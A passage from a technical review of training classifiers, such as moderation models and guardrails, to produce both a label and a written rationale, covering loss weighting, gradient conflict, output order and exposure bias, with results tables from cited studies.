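Research in 2026 found a similar effect in monitors, which are classifiers that check the behaviour of AI systems. They became less accurate as general instruction data diluted the classification data in training, and upweighting the classification data helped. This supports the mechanism, but because the added text was not rationales, it is only weak evidence of how much rationales lower accuracy.

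Recent work often uses region averages, but the evidence for them is limited. Ghita and colleagues trained models to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote a rationale and a label for each headline, and smaller models, made by removing parts of the large one, were trained to reproduce both. When every token had equal weight, training was unstable and the small models did not reliably learn to classify. They tried label weights from 0.01 to 0.99 and found 0.5 the most stable. They give no scores for the unweighted runs, so the size of the gain is unknown.

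Their comparison with label-only training is also inconclusive. When the small models learned from the large model's full token probabilities, those that also learned rationales had higher macro-F1 than those that learned only labels. But the label-only training was unstable, and its accuracy collapsed on the largest dataset (400,000 headlines).

Ghita and Desai cite this earlier work as finding that balancing improved results over the unweighted loss. They used a label weight of 0.5 in all their own main runs with rationales and reported no unweighted baseline.

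Learned weights did not reliably prevent a loss of accuracy. Islam and Surdeanu compared their guardrail with a classifier that used the same underlying network but learned only the labels. They trained and tested both on three datasets and measured F1 on the unsafe class. With 304 million parameters, the guardrail scored 0.2, 0.7 and 4.1 points higher than the label-only classifier. With 86 million parameters, it scored 0.8, 0.4 and 7.9 points lower, although they report that further tuning reduced the largest deficit.

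The smaller network may have lacked the capacity to learn to mark words. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned weights, because the guardrail's loss also contained other new terms. Researchers tested those terms in an ablation, removing them to see what they contributed, but did not test the weights.

### A study that gave the rationale more weight

In *Resource-Limited Joint Multimodal Sentiment Reasoning and Classification*, Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify the sentiment of social-media posts that combine text and an image, and to write a rationale. They chose the opposite balance, weighting the rationale loss at 0.8 and the label loss at 0.2. In our example, these weights would give the label 7.7% of the loss if both losses were averages, and 0.14% if they were sums.

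They argue that writing a rationale is harder than choosing among three sentiments and so deserves more weight. But a harder task usually has a higher loss, which gives it more influence before anyone adds a weight. The argument is also about the quality of the rationales, and a model could write better ones without becoming more accurate.

Their next reason is that the rationale loss was sensitive to its weight. On one dataset, it settled at 0.0134 with a weight of 0.8 and at 0.0033 with a weight of 0.2, so the losses differed by about the same factor of four as the weights. If the reported losses already include the weights, dividing them out leaves 0.0168 and 0.0165, which are almost the same. If they do not, the larger weight went with a higher rationale loss, which does not support choosing it. On another dataset the gap was twelvefold, too large for the weights alone to explain, but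 the smaller weight again had the lower rationale loss.

The label loss, by contrast, ended at about the same value under different weights. This suggests that a low weight did little harm to label prediction on such a simple task, but gives no reason to expect that it would help.

The most relevant reason is that a weight of 0.8 for the rationale reportedly performed best on both validation and test data in Shangguan and colleagues' experiments. They also tried weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and of 0.2 for the rationale and 0.8 for the label, but they publish no scores for these alternatives, so the advantage could be several points or smaller than the variation between seeds.

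Adding rationales raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.9% to 83.2% and from 74.2% to 76.9% on two datasets of posts with images. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.8% and from 74.2% to 75.0%, gains of about ten test examples each. There were no repeated runs, so the Twitter gains could easily be due to chance. Still, accuracy did not fall on any of the four datasets, so a low label weight does not always make joint training worse than label-only training.

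In the examples that Shangguan and colleagues print, the rationale ends by naming the sentiment, so some of the loss weight on the rationale also trains the model to choose the right label. This may have helped label accuracy.

### Choosing a checkpoint by total loss

Dilution can also affect which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, researchers keep. They often choose the one with the lowest validation loss. If that loss includes the rationale, they can end up choosing a checkpoint that predicts the rationale's wording slightly better but the labels much worse.

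Suppose checkpoint A has the losses from our example, 0.4 on the label and an average of 1.20 over the 60 rationale tokens, for a total of 72.4. Checkpoint B has a label loss of 0.7, about what random guessing between two labels would give, but its average rationale loss is slightly lower, at 1.19. Its total is 0.7 + 60 × 1.19 = 72.1, so the rule selects B. Giving the label loss and the average rationale loss equal weight would select A, which would average 0.80 against 0.945 for B.

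The checkpoint with the lowest total loss is likely to have worse label accuracy than an earlier one when the two tasks learn at different speeds. Shangguan and colleagues found that rationale writing converged more slowly than classification. A model may therefore reach its best label accuracy early, then start to overfit the labels while its rationales are still improving. The improving rationales keep lowering the total loss, so the later checkpoint is selected.

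Wiegreffe and colleagues used the combined loss to decide when to stop training, so they may have stopped their label-first model before or after its label accuracy peaked. That could account for part of the four points the model lost on CommonsenseQA. Testing this would require the label accuracy of each checkpoint.

Tracking the label loss separately is better, but it can still get worse when accuracy doesn't. When Ghita and colleagues trained a model with LoRA on rationales and labels, macro-F1 rose with more training data and then levelled off, while the loss on the correct label fell and then rose. The loss can rise this way if a model makes the same number of mistakes but with more confidence.

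If the goal is accurate labels, it is more direct to have each checkpoint label the validation posts and keep the one with the highest macro-F1, as *Reason2Decide* does. The validation set needs enough examples of the rare class. With only 20 violating posts, detecting one more raises recall by five percentage points, which may change which checkpoint is kept.

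## How the two tasks interfere in shared parameters, and how outputs are separated

When the label and the rationale share parameters, an update that improves the rationales can make the labels worse. This task interference can lower label accuracy even when the label has a large share of the loss, because loss weights change the size of each task's gradient but not its direction. Researchers have tried to prevent it by modifying the gradients during training, or by giving the label and the rationale separate prompts or output layers.

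### When gradients conflict

Suppose the moderation model has only two parameters. On one batch of posts, the gradient of the label loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the rationale loss is (−2, 1). Training subtracts ηd from the parameters, where d is a direction and η is a small step size. Each loss then falls by about η times the dot product of its gradient with d (the sum of the products of matching entries).

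With a plain sum of the two losses, d = (1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (−1, 1). The dot product of d with the label gradient is −1, so the label loss rises by η. Its dot product with the rationale gradient is 3, so the rationale loss falls by 3η. The total loss therefore falls by 2η, and someone monitoring only the total would miss the rise in label loss.

A weight w on the rationale loss changes the direction to d = (1 − 2w, w). The label loss falls in proportion to 1 − 2w, so it rises when w is above 0.5. The rationale loss falls in proportion to 5w − 2, so it rises when w is below 0.4. Only weights between 0.4 and 0.5 lower both losses.

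*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions. In our example it is −2/√5, or about −0.89.

The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle. If the rationale gradient is r times as long as the label gradient and the cosine is c, a plain sum raises the label loss when

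1 + r · c < 0

A cosine of −0.1 between the label and rationale gradients is enough to raise the label loss if the rationale gradient's norm is more than ten times the label gradient's. By the rough figures in the discussion of token dilution, that ratio is about 16 or more for one label token and 60 rationale tokens. Dilution and interference can therefore compound each other, because with a long rationale even a slight conflict between the gradients can raise the label loss.

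A step that raises the label loss can be harmless, since later steps may lower it again. Yu, Kumar and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves, because their sum still leads toward a lower total loss. They expect damage when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss also has high curvature, meaning its slope changes quickly along the step. The task with the longer gradient then improves less than its slope would suggest, and the other task worsens more than expected.

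### Projecting the conflict away

Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves the gradients alone when the cosine is zero or positive. When it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

label: (1, 0) − (−2/5) × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

rationale: (−2, 1) − (−2/1) × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The fractions are the dot product of the two gradients, −2, divided by the squared length of the gradient being projected away. The results sum to (0.2, 1.4). A step against this sum lowers both losses, the label loss by 0.2η and the rationale loss by η. Yu, Kumar and colleagues report gains on image tasks and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, including a gain of more than 30 percentage points in one reinforcement-learning comparison.

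However, a plain weighted sum can produce the same step. The PCGrad direction (0.2, 1.4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (−2, 1), so a rationale weight of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and a learning rate three times as high would give the same result. With two conflicting tasks, PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that it recalculates at every step. If the right weights hardly change during training, an engineer could find them with an ordinary search and skip the projection.

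In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested PCGrad and other specialised methods on machine translation. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as varying the loss weights. The results formed a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. The specialised methods reached points on that curve but did not improve on it, and in most runs the weights they implied barely changed.

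When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far fewer examples, a plain mixture of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. They also compute a separate gradient for each task, which cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A plain model four times as deep trained at about the same speed and did better on both languages.

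Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar result without tuning the weights. When they added standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping, an equally weighted sum of the task losses matched or beat the specialised methods on image and reinforcement-learning tasks. They suspect that the specialised methods work partly by limiting overfitting.

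Both studies suggest that some published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates and found that the choice of grid changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Repeating a run with several seeds, as careful studies of rationales do, would not reveal the effect of the grid.

Gradient projection has done better in more recent work on language models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the projection separately to each module of the network, so that a conflict in one unimportant module doesn't alter the update everywhere else. With two base models, the modular version scored higher on chat and instruction following than projection over the whole network or other multi-task methods. But the methods listed for comparison, such as averaging separately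 trained models, did not include a thorough search over task weights, so this result does not answer Xin and colleagues' objection. None of these studies trained a model on labels and rationales.

### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published the angle between the label gradient and the rationale gradient in a text classifier. The closest measurement comes from *Muted Distillation* (2026), which studies agents, models that carry out tasks over several turns. In each turn, the agent writes a thought and then the rest of its output. Before training a 4-billion-parameter model to learn both parts from a much larger one, the researchers computed the gradients for each part on 630 turns.

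The gradients from the thought and from the rest of the output were almost at right angles. The median cosine between them was 0.007, half of the values lay between −0.03 and 0.05, and 86% were within 0.1 of zero. The cosine was negative in 45% of turns, so training on the thought was about as likely to help the rest of the output as to hinder it. But the thought's gradient made up most of the combined update.

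If labels and rationales behave in the same way, training on the rationale would raise the label loss on some posts and lower it on others, and these effects would largely cancel over many batches. The harm would then come from the size of the rationale gradient and the noise it adds, which loss weights address. The comparison may not hold, however, because a label is a single decision, unlike the text an agent writes after its thought. The angle between the two gradients might also change once the model has learned the easy parts of both tasks.

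PCGrad's projection barely changes the combined update when the two tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) proves this and reports only marginal gains from projection in its video experiments. Projection could still protect a short label gradient from a much longer rationale gradient, because even a small opposing component of the longer gradient may outweigh the shorter one. Giving the label loss more weight would have much the same effect.

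Interference occurs when researchers train a language model to judge its own work. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems and also trained them to predict whether their own solutions were correct. The prediction was the probability of one otherwise unused token at the end of the solution. Before training, this probability was about e⁻²³, or one in ten billion.

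When Yang and colleagues trained the prediction with cross-entropy, which pushes the probability toward 1 after a correct solution, the model's rewards for solving problems dropped markedly. They replaced it with a squared-error loss that pushes the probability up only to about e⁻¹³, roughly two in a million. That rise is still a clear signal because the starting value hardly varies between problems. The table shows how adding this loss affects average accuracy in mathematics and a score for judging solutions, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect ones.

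| Base model | Mathematics, without the added loss | Mathematics, with it | Judging, without it | Judging, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.4 | 51.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.1 | 49.2 | 79.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |

Even the gentler loss harmed reasoning more when it had a larger weight. This suggests that interference depends on both the added task's weight and how far the task forces the model's probabilities to move. The evidence applies to rationales only by analogy, because in Yang and colleagues' experiment a one-token judgement disturbed the writing of long text, whereas the concern with rationales is that long text disturbs a one-token label. Their comparison of the two losses also uses training curves for only one model.

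A classifier can show the same one-way damage. Before building their two-output system, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on labels alone, through a classification head, and checked its generated text during training. From the start, the text agreed less and less with the head's labels. After the 11th epoch the model could barely produce usable text, and by the 13th most of its output was meaningless word fragments. Learning the labels had overwritten parameters that the model needed for writing.

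This shows that the two abilities share parameters, but not that learning to write rationales interferes with labeling. The only evidence that it does is the accuracy differences already described, which dilution, output order or poor rationales could also explain.

### Separate prompts for the label and the rationale

The best-known test of separate prompts is *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, wrote the rationales by imitating about ten worked examples per task. The researchers then trained much smaller T5 models on both the label prompt and the rationale prompt, and tested them with the label prompt alone.

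They compared this with label-only fine-tuning and with training on a single string. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later added a loss that links the two prompts. The table gives T5-Base's accuracy on two natural language inference datasets (e-SNLI and the harder ANLI), on CommonsenseQA, and on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

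| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| One string, rationale first | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate prompts | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |
| Separate prompts and linking loss | 89.50 | 51.20 | 63.88 | 68.00 |

Separate prompts beat label-only fine-tuning on all four datasets, by 6.0 points on ANLI and by 1.1 to 2.9 on the others. Training with the single string came within a point of label-only fine-tuning on every dataset. With separate prompts, a model trained with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI data did better than the label-only model trained on all of it. The gain on ANLI was still 4.6 points when a 20-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales.

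The e-SNLI gain looks less impressive next to other T5-Base results. Hase and colleagues' label-only baseline on the same task scored 1.5 points above the best result in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, and separate prompts barely improved it. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparison with a label-only model that had not reached its full accuracy.

The comparison with a single string doesn't isolate interference either. The single string put the rationale first and used one loss for all the tokens, whereas separate prompts gave the label its own loss term. The gain could therefore have come from the output order, the balance of the loss, or the separate prompts themselves. A single string with the label first and a separately weighted label loss would have been a better control.

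Separate outputs may not reduce conflict between gradients, because both prompts still update the same parameters. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, compared models that have a separate decoder for each task with models that use one text decoder for every task. They found about the same amount of directional conflict in both designs, and similar effects of the tasks on each other's performance. If that also holds for labels and rationales, separation probably helps by changing the loss and making the label independent of the written rationale.

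Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*, used a single prompt that asked the model whether a statement was toxic and then for a rationale, but computed a separate loss for each part. They averaged each loss over its own tokens and added the two with equal weight. ChatGPT wrote the rationales. Where its answer was wrong, they dropped the rationale but kept the example with its correct label.

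With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.99% to 87.53% on one dataset, from 84.0% to 85.1% on another and from 85.0% to 86.4% on a third. The test sets had 940 to 1,000 statements, so the gains equal 11 to 24 more correct statements, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied across seeds. On the first dataset they also trained Flan-T5 models, which gained 2.0 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.8 at 770 million and 0.3 at 220 million. Interference could produce this pattern, since a small model has less capacity for two tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that larger models learn to write better rationales.

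### Linking the two prompts again

Chen, Huang and colleagues worried that separate prompts go too far, because nothing in the loss requires what the model learns for the rationale to help with the label. They therefore tried to raise the mutual information between the model's internal states under the two prompts, which measures how much one tells us about the other. Mutual information is hard to compute, so they used a substitute. For each prompt, the model produces a probability for every vocabulary entry at every output position. They kept the highest value for each entry across positions, which gives one list of numbers per prompt, and used cross-entropy to measure the mismatch between the two lists:

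L = 0.5 · L_label + 0.5 · L_rationale + 0.1 · L_link

This loss is only loosely connected to the theory because its derivation uses an upper bound on the mutual information, and raising that bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information rises.

Adding the linking loss to separate prompts raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ANLI, 0.6 on CommonsenseQA and 2.5 on SVAMP, but made no difference on e-SNLI. With a 60-million-parameter T5, it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points on ANLI and CommonsenseQA and 4.5 on SVAMP, and lowered it by 0.2 on e-SNLI. The largest gains were on SVAMP, which is an arithmetic task rather than a classification task.

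Another of their experiments casts doubt on the ANLI gain. When they replaced cross-entropy in the linking loss with Kullback–Leibler divergence, accuracy on ANLI fell from 51.2% to 42.0%, which is lower than with label-only fine-tuning. The two measures of mismatch differ only by a term for how spread out one of the distributions is. If such a small change can move accuracy by nine points, a 1.6-point gain without repeated runs is weak evidence.

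### A classification head that reads only the prompt

CLSGen, a system by Yoon and colleagues, separates the outputs inside the network. A classification head gives a label before the model writes a rationale and a second label in words. Training minimizes the unweighted sum of the head's loss and the text loss. Both losses update the same LoRA matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the two tasks can still interfere, but a badly written rationale can't change the head's label because the head gives it first.

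They tested it on predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days, and on deciding whether a medical abstract supports a claim. The scores below are ROC-AUC.

| Method | Death within 30 days | Death within 90 days | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama, states a probability | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.903 |
| Prompted Llama, ten answers combined | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.938 |
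| Small convolutional network, labels only | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| CLSGen's classification head | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.946 |

CLSGen has the highest score on every task, but the table can't show whether the rationales raised or lowered its accuracy. The text-only baselines were not fine-tuned. The only baseline trained on labels is a convolutional network, a much smaller and older kind of model, and it ties with CLSGen on 30-day deaths. The table lacks the same Llama model with the same head, trained on labels alone. Yoon and colleagues trained such a model for their experiment on the breakdown of text but left it out of this comparison.

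Two other choices may have lowered the head's accuracy. The researchers picked the checkpoint using a score with three equal parts, one for the head's ROC-AUC and two for agreement between the head and the text. They also discarded inputs for which the rationale writer never reached the correct label. In the 30-day validation data, this would remove 138 of the 302 patients who died but only 101 of the 7,203 who survived, cutting the share of deaths from 4.0% to 2.3%. Yoon and colleagues recognise that losing examples of the rare class may make training harder, though some of those deaths may have been impossible to predict from the notes. Keeping the label and dropping only the rationale, as Zhang and colleagues do, would avoid the loss.

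### When the label and the rationale disagree

Separate outputs can contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues measured how often the head's label matched the label in the text using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 on both mortality tasks and 0.87 on the medical claims.

The head and the text can often disagree about the rare class even when kappa is near 0.6. Suppose each flags 50 of 1,000 posts, 31 of them in common. The two agree on 96.2% of all posts, and kappa is 0.60. But they disagree on 38 of the 69 posts that at least one of them flags, which are the posts a reviewer is most likely to look at.

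Most of the contradictions in CLSGen were between the head's label and the text. Yoon and colleagues asked another language model to infer a label from each rationale without showing it the label written after the rationale. The inferred label differed from the written one in less than 0.2% of the mortality cases and 4.8% of the medical claims. An operator could compare the inferred label with the head's label in the same way before showing a rationale to a reviewer.

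The two outputs would sometimes disagree even if both had learned the task perfectly. As with the post about bringing a bat, the text output can write the likelier rationale and then label a post "allowed" when the head flags it.

Separate prompts have the same weakness. Chen, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 50 rationales per dataset and measured the correlation between the ratings and label correctness. For models trained with separate prompts, the correlation was 0.66 on CommonsenseQA but only 0.05 on e-SNLI and 0.26 on ANLI, and the last two were not statistically significant. Adding their linking loss barely changed the correlations on the two inference datasets, which were 0.03 and 0.26. On such tasks, a convincing rationale is little evidence that the label is right.

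A label and a rationale may not be closely connected even when the model writes them in one string. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked at which input words most affected each output of a model that writes the label first. In one example, the label "have fun" depended mainly on the words of that answer option, while the rationale depended on words from across the question.

A more direct remedy is to include the model's chosen label in the rationale prompt. This does not affect label accuracy, and it substantially improved the rationales in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023). The rationale could still fail to reflect the label. In one natural language inference example, the model wrote the same rationale for "neutral" as for "contradiction". An added training constraint made the rationale follow the assigned label, even when that label was wrong. A reviewer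 can then see the reasoning for the label, but can no longer use a mismatch between the two as a warning that the label may be wrong.

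## Whether the rationale comes before or after the label

When the rationale comes first, a mistake in it can cause a mistake in the label. Shi et al. and Su et al. both found that training on the same rationales produced more accurate labels when the label came first. Part of the difference comes from bad rationales, and part from how the model learns to use them.

### How a bad rationale leads to a wrong label

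Suppose our moderation model writes a sound rationale for 80% of posts. It labels 97% of posts correctly after a sound rationale and 35% after a bad one. Its accuracy is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.846

A direct classifier with 86% accuracy does better. To match it, the rationale-first model needs a share q of sound rationales such that

0.97q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.86, so q = 0.51 / 0.62 ≈ 0.823

Bad rationales are probably more common on hard posts, such as the one about bringing a bat, where a direct classifier also makes more mistakes. The direct classifier might correctly label 95% of the posts that get sound rationales and 50% of the rest, which also gives 86% overall. Writing a rationale first would then raise accuracy by two points on the 80% of posts with sound rationales and lower it by 15 points on the other 20%.

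A rationale that the model writes from the post contains no information that the post lacks, which limits how much it can improve label accuracy. It could still make the label easier to compute, as Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. That matters for a long calculation, but many classification tasks take few steps, so even a sound rationale may add little.

### Exposure bias

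Exposure bias arises because the model reads different rationales in training and at test time. With r* for the rationale in the training data and r̂ for the one the model writes, the label comes from

p(y | x, r*) in training, and p(y | x, r̂) at test time

In training, the rationale nearly always supports the correct label. The easiest way to lower the label loss is therefore to predict the label from the rationale, and the model isn't trained to detect when a rationale contradicts the post. This is why the model in the example scores only 35% after a bad rationale, when it could score 50% from the post alone. If it learned to ignore bad rationales, its accuracy would be 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.876, which is higher than the direct classifier's, even with no improvement in the rationales.

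Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested this with a pipeline in which GPT-2 wrote rationales and a BERT classifier read the input together with the rationale. They used e-SNLI and ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with more detailed human rationales. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rationales in training | Rationales at test time | ECQA | e-SNLI |
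|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| Human | Human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Human | Generated | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| Human, with further training on generated | Generated | 46.0 | 86.6 |

On ECQA, the classifier trained on human rationales scored little above the 20% expected from guessing when it had to read generated ones. Further training on generated rationales raised its accuracy by 21 points, to 46.0%. But the classifier without rationales was also close to guessing, while T5-Base scored above 60% on CommonsenseQA in other studies. The 46.0% is therefore poor evidence that rationales would help a competent classifier.

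The e-SNLI results are more informative because the baseline is strong. After the switch to generated rationales, the classifier scored 5.4 points lower than the one without rationales, and further training recovered 2.2 of those points. Exposure bias may still cause some of the remaining loss. GPT-2 was trained on the same examples, so it may have written better rationales for them than for new inputs, and the classifier may have learned to rely on them too heavily. Training the classifier on rationales generated for examples that GPT-2 had not seen would test this.

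Kunz and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-2 that learned to classify as well as write. Human raters judged only 11% of its ECQA rationales to be valid reasoning, compared with 29% for the version that only wrote rationales. But after further training, the classifier was about as accurate with either set (46.8% and 46.0%). It had apparently learned which parts of a rationale to rely on, which matters more for accuracy than how good the rationales look to people.

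Exposure bias is harder to identify when one model writes both the rationale and the label. Na trained moderation models on 127,465 examples, with and without a rationale before the label, using three seeds for each. T5-Base averaged an F1 of 73.0 with rationales and 80.0 without. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, averaged 81.4 either way. Na suggests that exposure bias caused T5's drop but did not test this, and Llama had the same mismatch between training and test, yet its F1 did not fall. T5 may also have needed more than the single pass through the data that every model got, because the rationales made its target much longer.

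### Whether the written rationale decides the label

Errors in the rationale can only affect the label if the label depends on the rationale, and Na argues that in moderation it mostly doesn't. When a rationale-first model wrote several new rationales for each input and Na took the majority label, the label changed on only 5.1% of inputs. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict the label. The probe gave the harmful class a probability of about 0.67 near the start of the rationale and about the same at the end. Na concludes that the model chooses a label before it writes the rationale, then justifies that label.

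The test with new rationales can't rule out that the label depends on the rationale. If a model misreads a post as banter, most of its rationales for that post will probably describe banter, so the label would stay the same even if it depended entirely on the rationale. A better test would replace the rationale with one for the opposite label and check whether the label changes. The probe is stronger evidence, but a flat average can hide changes on individual posts.

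A label that follows a rationale also tends to have a probability near 0 or 1. This is a problem for platforms that can tolerate very few false alarms, because they need to rank posts finely and flag only the most certain violations. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, for safety classification and for detecting invented facts. Reasoning generally improved the overall ranking. But when only 1% of harmless inputs could be flagged by mistake, the models found more true cases on most datasets with reasoning off, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

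### Both orders on the same question sets

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace's *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained three small models in both orders, rationale first and label first. Mistral-7B wrote the rationales after seeing the correct answers. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

| Training | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 |
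| Rationale-first | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 |
| Label-first | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 |
| Rationale-first, words shuffled | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 |
| Label-first, words shuffled | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 |

Label-first training also performed best and label-only training worst on OpenBookQA (science questions) and QuaRel (questions about how quantities such as friction and speed are related). Across the nine comparisons, label-first beat rationale-first by 0.6 to 9.0 points.

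Shuffling the words of each training rationale lowered label-first accuracy by at most three points, but made rationale-first models far less accurate. Label-first models evidently learned from the words even when they didn't form a coherent argument. Training on a selection of important words from each rationale worked about as well as training on the whole rationale. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked words at random, label-first models kept some of their gain over label-only models until more than 60% of the words were masked. At 60%, rationale-first models were already less accurate than label-only models.

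The accuracy of the shuffled rationale-first models probably collapsed because of missing answers as well as wrong ones. On QuaRel, which has two answer options, they scored between 21% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the masking experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues saw models fill the available length with mask symbols, often without reaching an answer. Shuffling may also have kept models from reaching an answer.

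Their gains over label-only training are less certain than the effect of order. They used the same learning rate for every model and format and don't report repeated runs. On OpenBookQA, label-only GPT-2 beat the newer Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which suggests that the label-only training was not well tuned. The tasks are also question answering, where background knowledge in the rationale may help more than it would in a task like sorting news by topic.

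Both experiments change the training target along with the output order. Shi and colleagues separated the two changes by testing one trained model in two ways. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model, trained with separate losses for the label and the rationale, averaged 77.0 when it gave the label directly and 65.5 when it wrote a rationale first. Because the parameters were the same, the 11.5-point difference must arise when the model produces its answer. Dilution and interference during training could explain it only by making the rationales worse.

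Results differ for models that have not been fine-tuned for the task. Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.1 with a rationale first and 62.9 without one. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tested seven reasoning strategies with ten models on five text-classification datasets, found that reasoning helped in some settings but not in others, depending partly on how subjective the task was. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that prompting for reasoning lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6% on fine-grained image classification, such as telling apart similar species. It also found that training on answers alone worked better than training on reasoning and answers. A gain from prompting therefore does not reliably show whether a fine-tuned classifier should write its rationale first.

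### A misleading label-only score

*GenCLS++* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared different orders of rationale and label on a classification task that requires some reasoning. Given a sentence before and after a revision, the model chose one of five types of edit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and tested each version with three prompts.

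| Fine-tuning | Label-first prompt | Rationale-first prompt | Long reasoning, then rationale and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-first | 76.73 | 57.05 | 57.40 |
| Rationale-first | 64.62 | 71.37 | 70.11 |
| Long reasoning, then rationale and label | 37.98 | 53.81 | 57.35 |
| Label-only | 76.60 | 69.81 | 74.57 |

With matching prompts, label-first training beat rationale-first training by 5.4 points, and long reasoning did far worse than either. With 2,312 test examples, these gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. Label-first training also scored 0.1 points above label-only training in the same table. But in He and colleagues' main comparison, a label-only model scored 82.74% on the same test set, six points above the label-first model. Whether label-first training lowers accuracy therefore depends on which label-only score is right.

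The difference most likely comes from the prompt. The 82.74% comes from a model trained and tested with the same plain prompt. The 76.60% comes from a prompt that asks for a label and then a rationale, a format that label-only training does not include.

The scores after reinforcement learning support this. The label-only model is evidently the same in both tables, since it ends with an accuracy of 85.86% and a macro-F1 of 84.72 in each. The main comparison gives its accuracy before reinforcement learning as 85.08%, with a prompt it had been trained on. This version had also learned to mark ambiguous training examples as "uncertain". If the same model scored 85.08% with one prompt and 76.60% with another, different training data can't explain the gap.

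Other tests in the same study show how much the requested format matters. The label-only model scored between 82% and 84% with every prompt that asked for a class name, with or without examples or definitions, but gave no valid answers when the prompt asked for a number. The better baseline is 82.74%, though some doubt remains because He et al. don't specify the training data for the 76.60% score.

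Compared with that baseline, label-first training lost 6.0 points and rationale-first training lost 11.4. The rationales may not explain the whole loss. He et al. kept a training example only if DeepSeek-R1 labelled it correctly all three times, so the models trained on rationales probably saw fewer hard examples than the label-only model.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies whether images persuade people, reports a similar drop. Asking four label-only models to write a rationale before the label lowered their balanced accuracy by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Over five seeds, models trained on rationales did as well as label-only models that answered directly, or better.

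*GRADE* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors, reports a more extreme case. After LoRA fine-tuning, turning on the model's thinking mode cut one of its scores from 0.72 to 0.22, because the model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems instead of giving labels. Additional training data restored the score to 0.72. A label-only baseline is fair only if the model can answer in the format it learned.

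### Reinforcement learning on the model's own rationales

Reinforcement learning can reduce exposure bias because the model trains on rationales it has written itself. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each post, the model writes several answers, and a rule rewards each one, for example with 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets an advantage:

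advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

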